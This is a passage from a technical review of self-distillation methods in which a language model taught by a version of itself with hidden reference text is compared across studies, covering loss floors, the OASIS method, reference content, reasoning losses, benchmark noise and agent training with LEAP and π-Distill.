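A student that cannot see the reference can at best learn the average of what the teacher would do with each possible reference, which is policy averaging again. Hossain and colleagues calculate the loss that remains. Let $z$ be the problem and the attempt so far, $R$ the hidden text, $A$ the teacher's next token and $\bar q$ the average of the teacher's distributions over the texts that fit $z$. The smallest possible expected loss is

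$$\mathbb E_{R\mid z}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid z,R)\,\big\|\,\bar q(\cdot\mid z)\big)\Big]=I(A;R\mid Z=z).$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which Strouse and colleagues used to measure how much Alice's actions revealed about her goal. Here it measures how much the teacher's next token reveals about the hidden text to someone who already knows $z$.

Suppose a problem has two equally likely reference solutions, one beginning with "Factor" and the other with "Square", and the teacher always begins as its reference does. The best student gives each word a probability of one half. Its loss is then $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ bit whichever reference the teacher has, and further training cannot lower it. If the teacher follows its reference 90 per cent of the time and otherwise uses the other word, the minimum loss is 0.53 bits. If the teacher begins the same way with either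 reference, the minimum loss is zero.

A student at the floor can still earn full marks. Both openings in the example lead to the right answer, so the student can pick one at random and continue sensibly without losing points. The same averaging did lose points in the poisoned doors example.

Hossain and colleagues also prove that the averaged student is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average. In the example, the student's next word has one bit of entropy and the teacher's has none. The entropy of their smallest student rose from 0.40 in the first third of training to 0.70 in the last.

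The loss used in training departs from this ideal because the program caps each token's contribution to the sum, at 0.05 in these experiments, to keep any one token from dominating. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Without the cap, the update pushes the third token's score up with a strength of 0.7, but with the cap it pushes that score down with a strength of 0.02. The cap thus removes most of the teacher's influence over the tokens it favours most strongly. Hossain and colleagues found that the cap removed at least 94 per cent of the positive part of the loss, so the theorem about the floor is only a rough guide to real training.

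### Finishing a failed attempt

To measure how much the reference helps, Hossain and colleagues took attempts that students had written early in training and cut each one off 10 to 90 per cent of the way through. The original model then finished each attempt with different kinds of help. The table shows how often it reached the right answer. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

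| Reference in the prompt | Failed attempt, 1.7B | Failed attempt, 4B | Correct attempt, 1.7B | Correct attempt, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student) | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Empty | 37% | 41% | 94% | 96% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |

With the full solution, the smaller model rescued 77 per cent of the failed attempts, compared with 37 per cent without it. When the original attempt had ended correctly, the model succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the solution and 95 per cent without it. Neither an empty reference nor another problem's solution helped, so the advantage came from the content of the correct solution.

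The advantage on failed attempts appears to fall from 40 points for the smaller model to 17 for the larger one. Some of that fall comes from the teacher's prompt and thinking mode, which lowered the larger model's success rate from 50 to 41 per cent when the reference was empty. Compared with an empty reference, the reference's content raised the success rate by 40 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger one.

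In ordinary self-distillation of the 1.7B model, most failed training attempts hit the length limit before giving an answer. These made up 62 per cent of all attempts, while 28 per cent reached a correct answer and about 10 per cent gave a wrong one.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that most of the teaching takes place where the student is least able to copy the teacher. The recovery test supports this only indirectly. It shows that the reference helps a great deal over a whole continuation of a failed attempt, but not that the individual tokens there are harder to copy. The average loss per token, which can't be smaller than the floor, was lower on failed attempts (0.18) than on correct ones (0.27).

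### Supervising only correct attempts

Their alternative, OASIS, has the student write eight attempts at each problem and checks the final answers. The teacher then scores only the shortest correct attempt, and OASIS skips problems with no correct attempt. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, instead of a worked solution. OASIS therefore needs the final answer to each problem, but no worked solution.

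The table shows the average gain over the untrained model, in percentage points, on three sets of competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Each model attempted every problem twelve times.

| Training method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Self-distillation, all attempts | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| OASIS, correct attempts only | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |
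| Self-distillation, all attempts, longer training | – | 3.74 | 2.16 |

The near-zero gain from self-distillation at 8B in the second row is largely a result of short training. Hossain and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in larger models to the reference adding less for stronger students, but a longer run, with four times as many problems, restored most of the gain. That run came within 0.1 points of OASIS at 4B, though OASIS kept a lead of about one point at 8B.

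OASIS also trained on only about half of the problems it saw, but it needed more computation. At 1.7B parameters, the student had to generate 43.5 million tokens, compared with 2.8 million for ordinary self-distillation.

Checking answers explains only part of the advantage, and choosing short attempts apparently mattered as much as choosing correct ones. In a test on AIME 2024, the researchers supervised the longest correct attempt at each problem instead of the shortest. The 1.7B student then scored 52.3 per cent, compared with 54.2 for the standard version, 53.9 for ordinary self-distillation and 51.5 for the untrained model.

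### Does the content of the hidden text matter?

OASIS did well with a teacher that had almost no privileged information, so the reference may contribute less than the method's original design assumes. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,319 problems in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They wrote six references for each problem, all with the same answer but different amounts of reasoning, and also trained students whose teacher had no reference. The teacher was in thinking mode, while the students trained on direct answers and were tested in thinking mode.

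The table gives some of the gains for Qwen3-1.7B, in percentage points. The middle column shows gains on held-out problems from the same collection after 100 training steps, and the last column shows gains on the three competitions after 50 steps.

| Teacher's reference | Same collection | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answer only | 2.4 | 3.7 |
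| Polished solution | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Full record of reasoning | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Training without any hidden text produced more than half of the best gain on the first test. Using the polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full record added 2 points after 50 steps. By step 100, every SmolLM3 student scored below the untrained model, though the one trained with the full record lost the least.

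Zhang and colleagues suggest that a teacher in thinking mode mainly helps the student use reasoning abilities it already has. The gains were largest on problems the model never solved in four direct answers but solved 62 per cent of the time in thinking mode. On this account, the student learns mostly from its own thinking mode and a little from the reference.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, came closer to isolating the effect of information. In some runs, the teacher and student both answered directly, so they differed only in the reference the teacher saw, and without it the student would have had nothing to learn. The researchers gave the teacher either the correct solution or the solution to another problem as the reference.

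In mathematics, students did better when their teacher had an unrelated solution than when it had the correct one. Qwen3-8B students averaged 67.6 per cent on four benchmarks with the unrelated solution and 59.5 per cent with the correct one. The smaller models also did better with unrelated solutions on all three competitions, but they gained nothing from them when trained on science problems.

One possible explanation is that the prompt also tells the teacher to explore different approaches and to backtrack. A teacher given an unrelated solution has more reason to do both, because it can't rely on the answer. The experiments do not test this explanation.

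Each condition had only one training run, and the gains over the untrained model are hard to interpret because the tests penalised repetition more heavily for these students. That difference in penalty does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of reference. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect, a loss of about 2 points, when they replaced a correct reference with one from another problem. They used thinking mode for the teacher and the tests, so both results can be right.

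When Shrestha and Tessier put the teacher in thinking mode, the correct solution gave no consistent benefit for the 8B model. For the 4B model, it raised the mathematics average by about 9 points but lowered the science average by about 1. The content of the reference can matter a lot, but its effect depends on the model, the subject and how the teacher reasons.

Robert and Qader propose the rule that hidden text helps only if the student can reconstruct it when working alone. By this rule, a hint or a plan should teach better than a full solution, and they cite a comparison in which a larger model taught a smaller one and hints did best. But in Shrestha and Tessier's tests with a teacher that answered directly, students taught from abstract hints scored 31 per cent on AIME 2024, while those taught from full solutions scored 61 per cent. The rule is a reasonable guess about copying, but it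 doesn't yet reliably predict which kind of hidden text will teach best.

Researchers also disagree about which attempts are worth supervising. According to Robert and Qader, Armandpour and colleagues found that the teacher's corrections pointed towards success mainly on failed attempts and were little more than noise on correct ones. This appears to contradict the case for OASIS, though a correction can point the right way and still depend on information the student can't use. Armandpour and colleagues also measured the direction of the corrections outside training, and no one has yet used their finding to produce the large improvement that seems possible.

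### Why reasoning models can get worse

Self-distillation can also lower a model's scores. According to Robert and Qader, Kaur and colleagues found losses of up to 17 per cent of the original score in models that reason at length before answering. They attribute the losses to the teacher, which knows the solution and so has little need for words such as "wait" and "maybe", just as the expert in the lighthouse corridor never had to turn back. These words often mark the points where a model reconsiders. The student learns to use them less, although it still has to search for the answer.

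A student can also become more accurate on average while losing some of its ways of solving problems. Nicolicioiu and colleagues, again as reported by Robert and Qader, gave the teacher correct solutions sampled from the student's own attempts. Qwen3-8B's average success rate rose from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The sampled solutions usually used the model's most common method, so training strengthened that method and weakened rarer ones that also worked.

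Zhang and colleagues reproduced the harm but cast doubt on the explanation based on hesitation. With the same teacher, problems and references, students in both model families improved when trained on short direct answers but got worse when trained on long attempts in thinking mode. The teacher discouraged words of reconsideration in both kinds of attempt, so this alone cannot explain why only the long ones did harm. When the researchers trained students on direct answers without applying the training loss to those words, the students used them about as often as before and were no more accurate.

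The switch to long attempts changed several things at once. The teacher scored only the first 1,024 tokens, which covered all of a direct answer but only the beginning of a long attempt. Scoring 4,096 tokens, or 1,024 tokens spread across the attempt, did not clearly help. The cause of the losses is still unknown, and the teacher's lack of hesitation is one possible cause.

### How much a few points mean

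Many of these conclusions depend on differences of one to four points. An AIME test has only thirty questions, so one question changes a single run's score by 3.3 points. Robert and Qader cite differences of up to fifteen points between two runs of the same model that differ only in random sampling. Averaging twelve attempts per question reduces this noise, but it doesn't make thirty questions representative of mathematics.

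In Zhang and colleagues' study, students with answer-only references gained 3.7 points on the three competitions, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 6.4, even after averaging four training runs. Hossain and colleagues used the same competitions and generally trained each student once. The drop from 3.05 to 0.14 points between their smallest and largest models is about as large as the likely uncertainty in either figure.

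The choice of when to stop training can also create a gain. Zhao and colleagues' original 1.7B student reached 43.9 per cent on AIME 2025 at its best checkpoint but 41.1 per cent at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues at first found that scoring more of each long attempt gave an advantage of about four points, but this fell below one point when they compared students after the same number of training steps.

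Comparisons with the untrained model have two further problems. Some models' original training data included AIME 2024 questions, and Robert and Qader note that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not of some other model families. Controls with empty or unrelated references are therefore more informative than a gain over the starting score.

### Advice that an agent can act on

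The hidden facts are more like hidden goals when a language model acts in an environment. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, an agent may have to find a mug, heat it and put it in a cabinet. The instructions don't include the mug's location, and the agent can't work it out by reasoning, so it has to look.

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, trained agents for such tasks with LEAP, an earlier method related to self-distillation. The student plays, and a teacher that knows where the objects are reviews the games the student lost. At each step that needs correcting, the teacher writes a better action and a reason for it. The student then trains on all the corrections so far, as in DAgger, and plays again.

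The teacher's prompt tells it to use the answer without revealing it. In one example, the student is opening drawers one by one to find a phone that is on a desk. The teacher advises searching the desks first because phones are often there. The student can apply this reasoning in another house, whereas being told "the phone is on desk 1" would teach it only to guess.

Choudhury and Sodhi give a bound that shows the trade-off. After $N$ rounds, at least one of the student's policies satisfies

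$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\;\ge\;\frac{J(\pi^E)}{T}-H\big(\epsilon+\gamma(N)\big),$$

where $J$ is expected return, $T$ is the length of the episode and $H$ measures how hard it is for the teacher to recover from a mistake. The term $\gamma(N)$ is the average error left by training, and $\epsilon$ is the difference between the teacher's choices and those of the best policy without its information. A teacher that uses more hidden information may earn a higher return $J(\pi^E)$, but it also increases $\epsilon$.

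The researchers tested five versions of the teacher, from one that barely used the hidden information to one that revealed it freely. The student's success rate started at 65.7 per cent. After one round, it rose to 73.1 per cent with the teacher that revealed the least and 91.0 per cent with the middle one, but fell to 5.2 per cent with the teacher that revealed the most.

In most experiments the teacher was GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the student, Llama3-8B. The student's best success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld games was 91.8 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-4o. In an online shopping task, the student scored 61.8 and GPT-4o scored 58.4. In a coding task, a student with 70 billion parameters scored 71.8 per cent, roughly matching GPT-4o's 71.3 per cent, while one with 8 billion reached only 49.9 per cent.

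GPT-4o earned these scores without the hidden information, so the student outperformed its unaided teacher. The bound applies to the informed teacher, which would not need to search for the mug. The student did better in ALFWorld mainly because it searched more efficiently. GPT-4o also looked in likely places first, but its expectations came from general text, while the corrections taught the student where objects tend to be in this game.

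When Llama3-8B acted as its own informed teacher, its success rate rose from 65.7 to 82.1 and then to 91.8 per cent, the same final rate as with GPT-4o as the teacher. The teacher was no more able than the student, so the improvement came from the hidden information. Choudhury and Sodhi caution that other tasks may need a stronger teacher to turn hidden information into good advice.

### Training both roles together

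A model may need practice to make good use of hidden text. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) found that showing a model a successful agent's actions sometimes lowered its score at first, so they trained the informed and uninformed versions of the model together.

Some companies let customers see what their strongest models do but hide the reasoning behind it, and the π-Distill method addresses this problem. The researchers recorded successful runs by DeepSeek V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and used only the actions from those runs as the hidden text. The teacher's prompt contained either the full list of actions, only the names of the tools DeepSeek had used, or a hint that the model being trained had written from the recording.

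One network plays both roles. The teacher $\pi_T$ acts with the hidden text in its prompt and trains to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_T}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S),$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\pi_S$ the student. As in Messikommer and colleagues' method, the penalty discourages behaviour that the student would be unlikely to produce. The student learns from the teacher's runs, with more weight on those that earned a high reward. Because the two share all their parameters, training one also changes the other. A setting $\alpha$ divides the effort, from 0 for training only the student's objective to 1 for only the teacher's.

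Penaloza and colleagues also tested a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the student acts and receives the task reward. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B without hidden text, averaged over three runs, on a travel-planning benchmark and two customer-service benchmarks. The agents trained on the retail customer-service tasks but not on the airline tasks.

| Agent | Travel planning | Retail service | Airline service |
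|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Copying DeepSeek's actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| Self-distillation with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, student's objective only | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| π-Distill, both objectives | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| π-Distill, teacher's objective only | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |
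| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |

In travel planning, the best student almost matched DeepSeek, the much larger model whose actions had served as the hidden text. In customer service, it remained far behind. This may be because the small model lacks the skill for those conversations, which a list of actions cannot supply. The teacher was the 8B model with DeepSeek's actions in view, not DeepSeek itself, so comparing the student with DeepSeek mixes a difference in ability with any shortfall due to missing information.

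The students did beat agents trained on DeepSeek's reasoning as well as its actions, by a wide margin in travel planning and a small one in retail. The airline results are less certain, because that test has only fifty tasks and the scores varied widely between runs.

The best kind of hidden text depended on the method. With π-Distill, students generally ended up worse when the text changed the model's behaviour a lot at the start. Tool names alone changed its behaviour little, and in retail service they worked best when training used only the student's objective. When training used only the teacher's objective, tool names led to a different failure, in which the two roles soon behaved identically and the teacher had learned to ignore the text. Training both objectives was the most reliable choice across models and kinds of text, though seldom by much.

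With self-distillation, the full list of actions usually worked best, even though it created a larger difference between teacher and student. The exception was Qwen3-8B in retail service, where the full list created the largest difference of all and gave the worst result.
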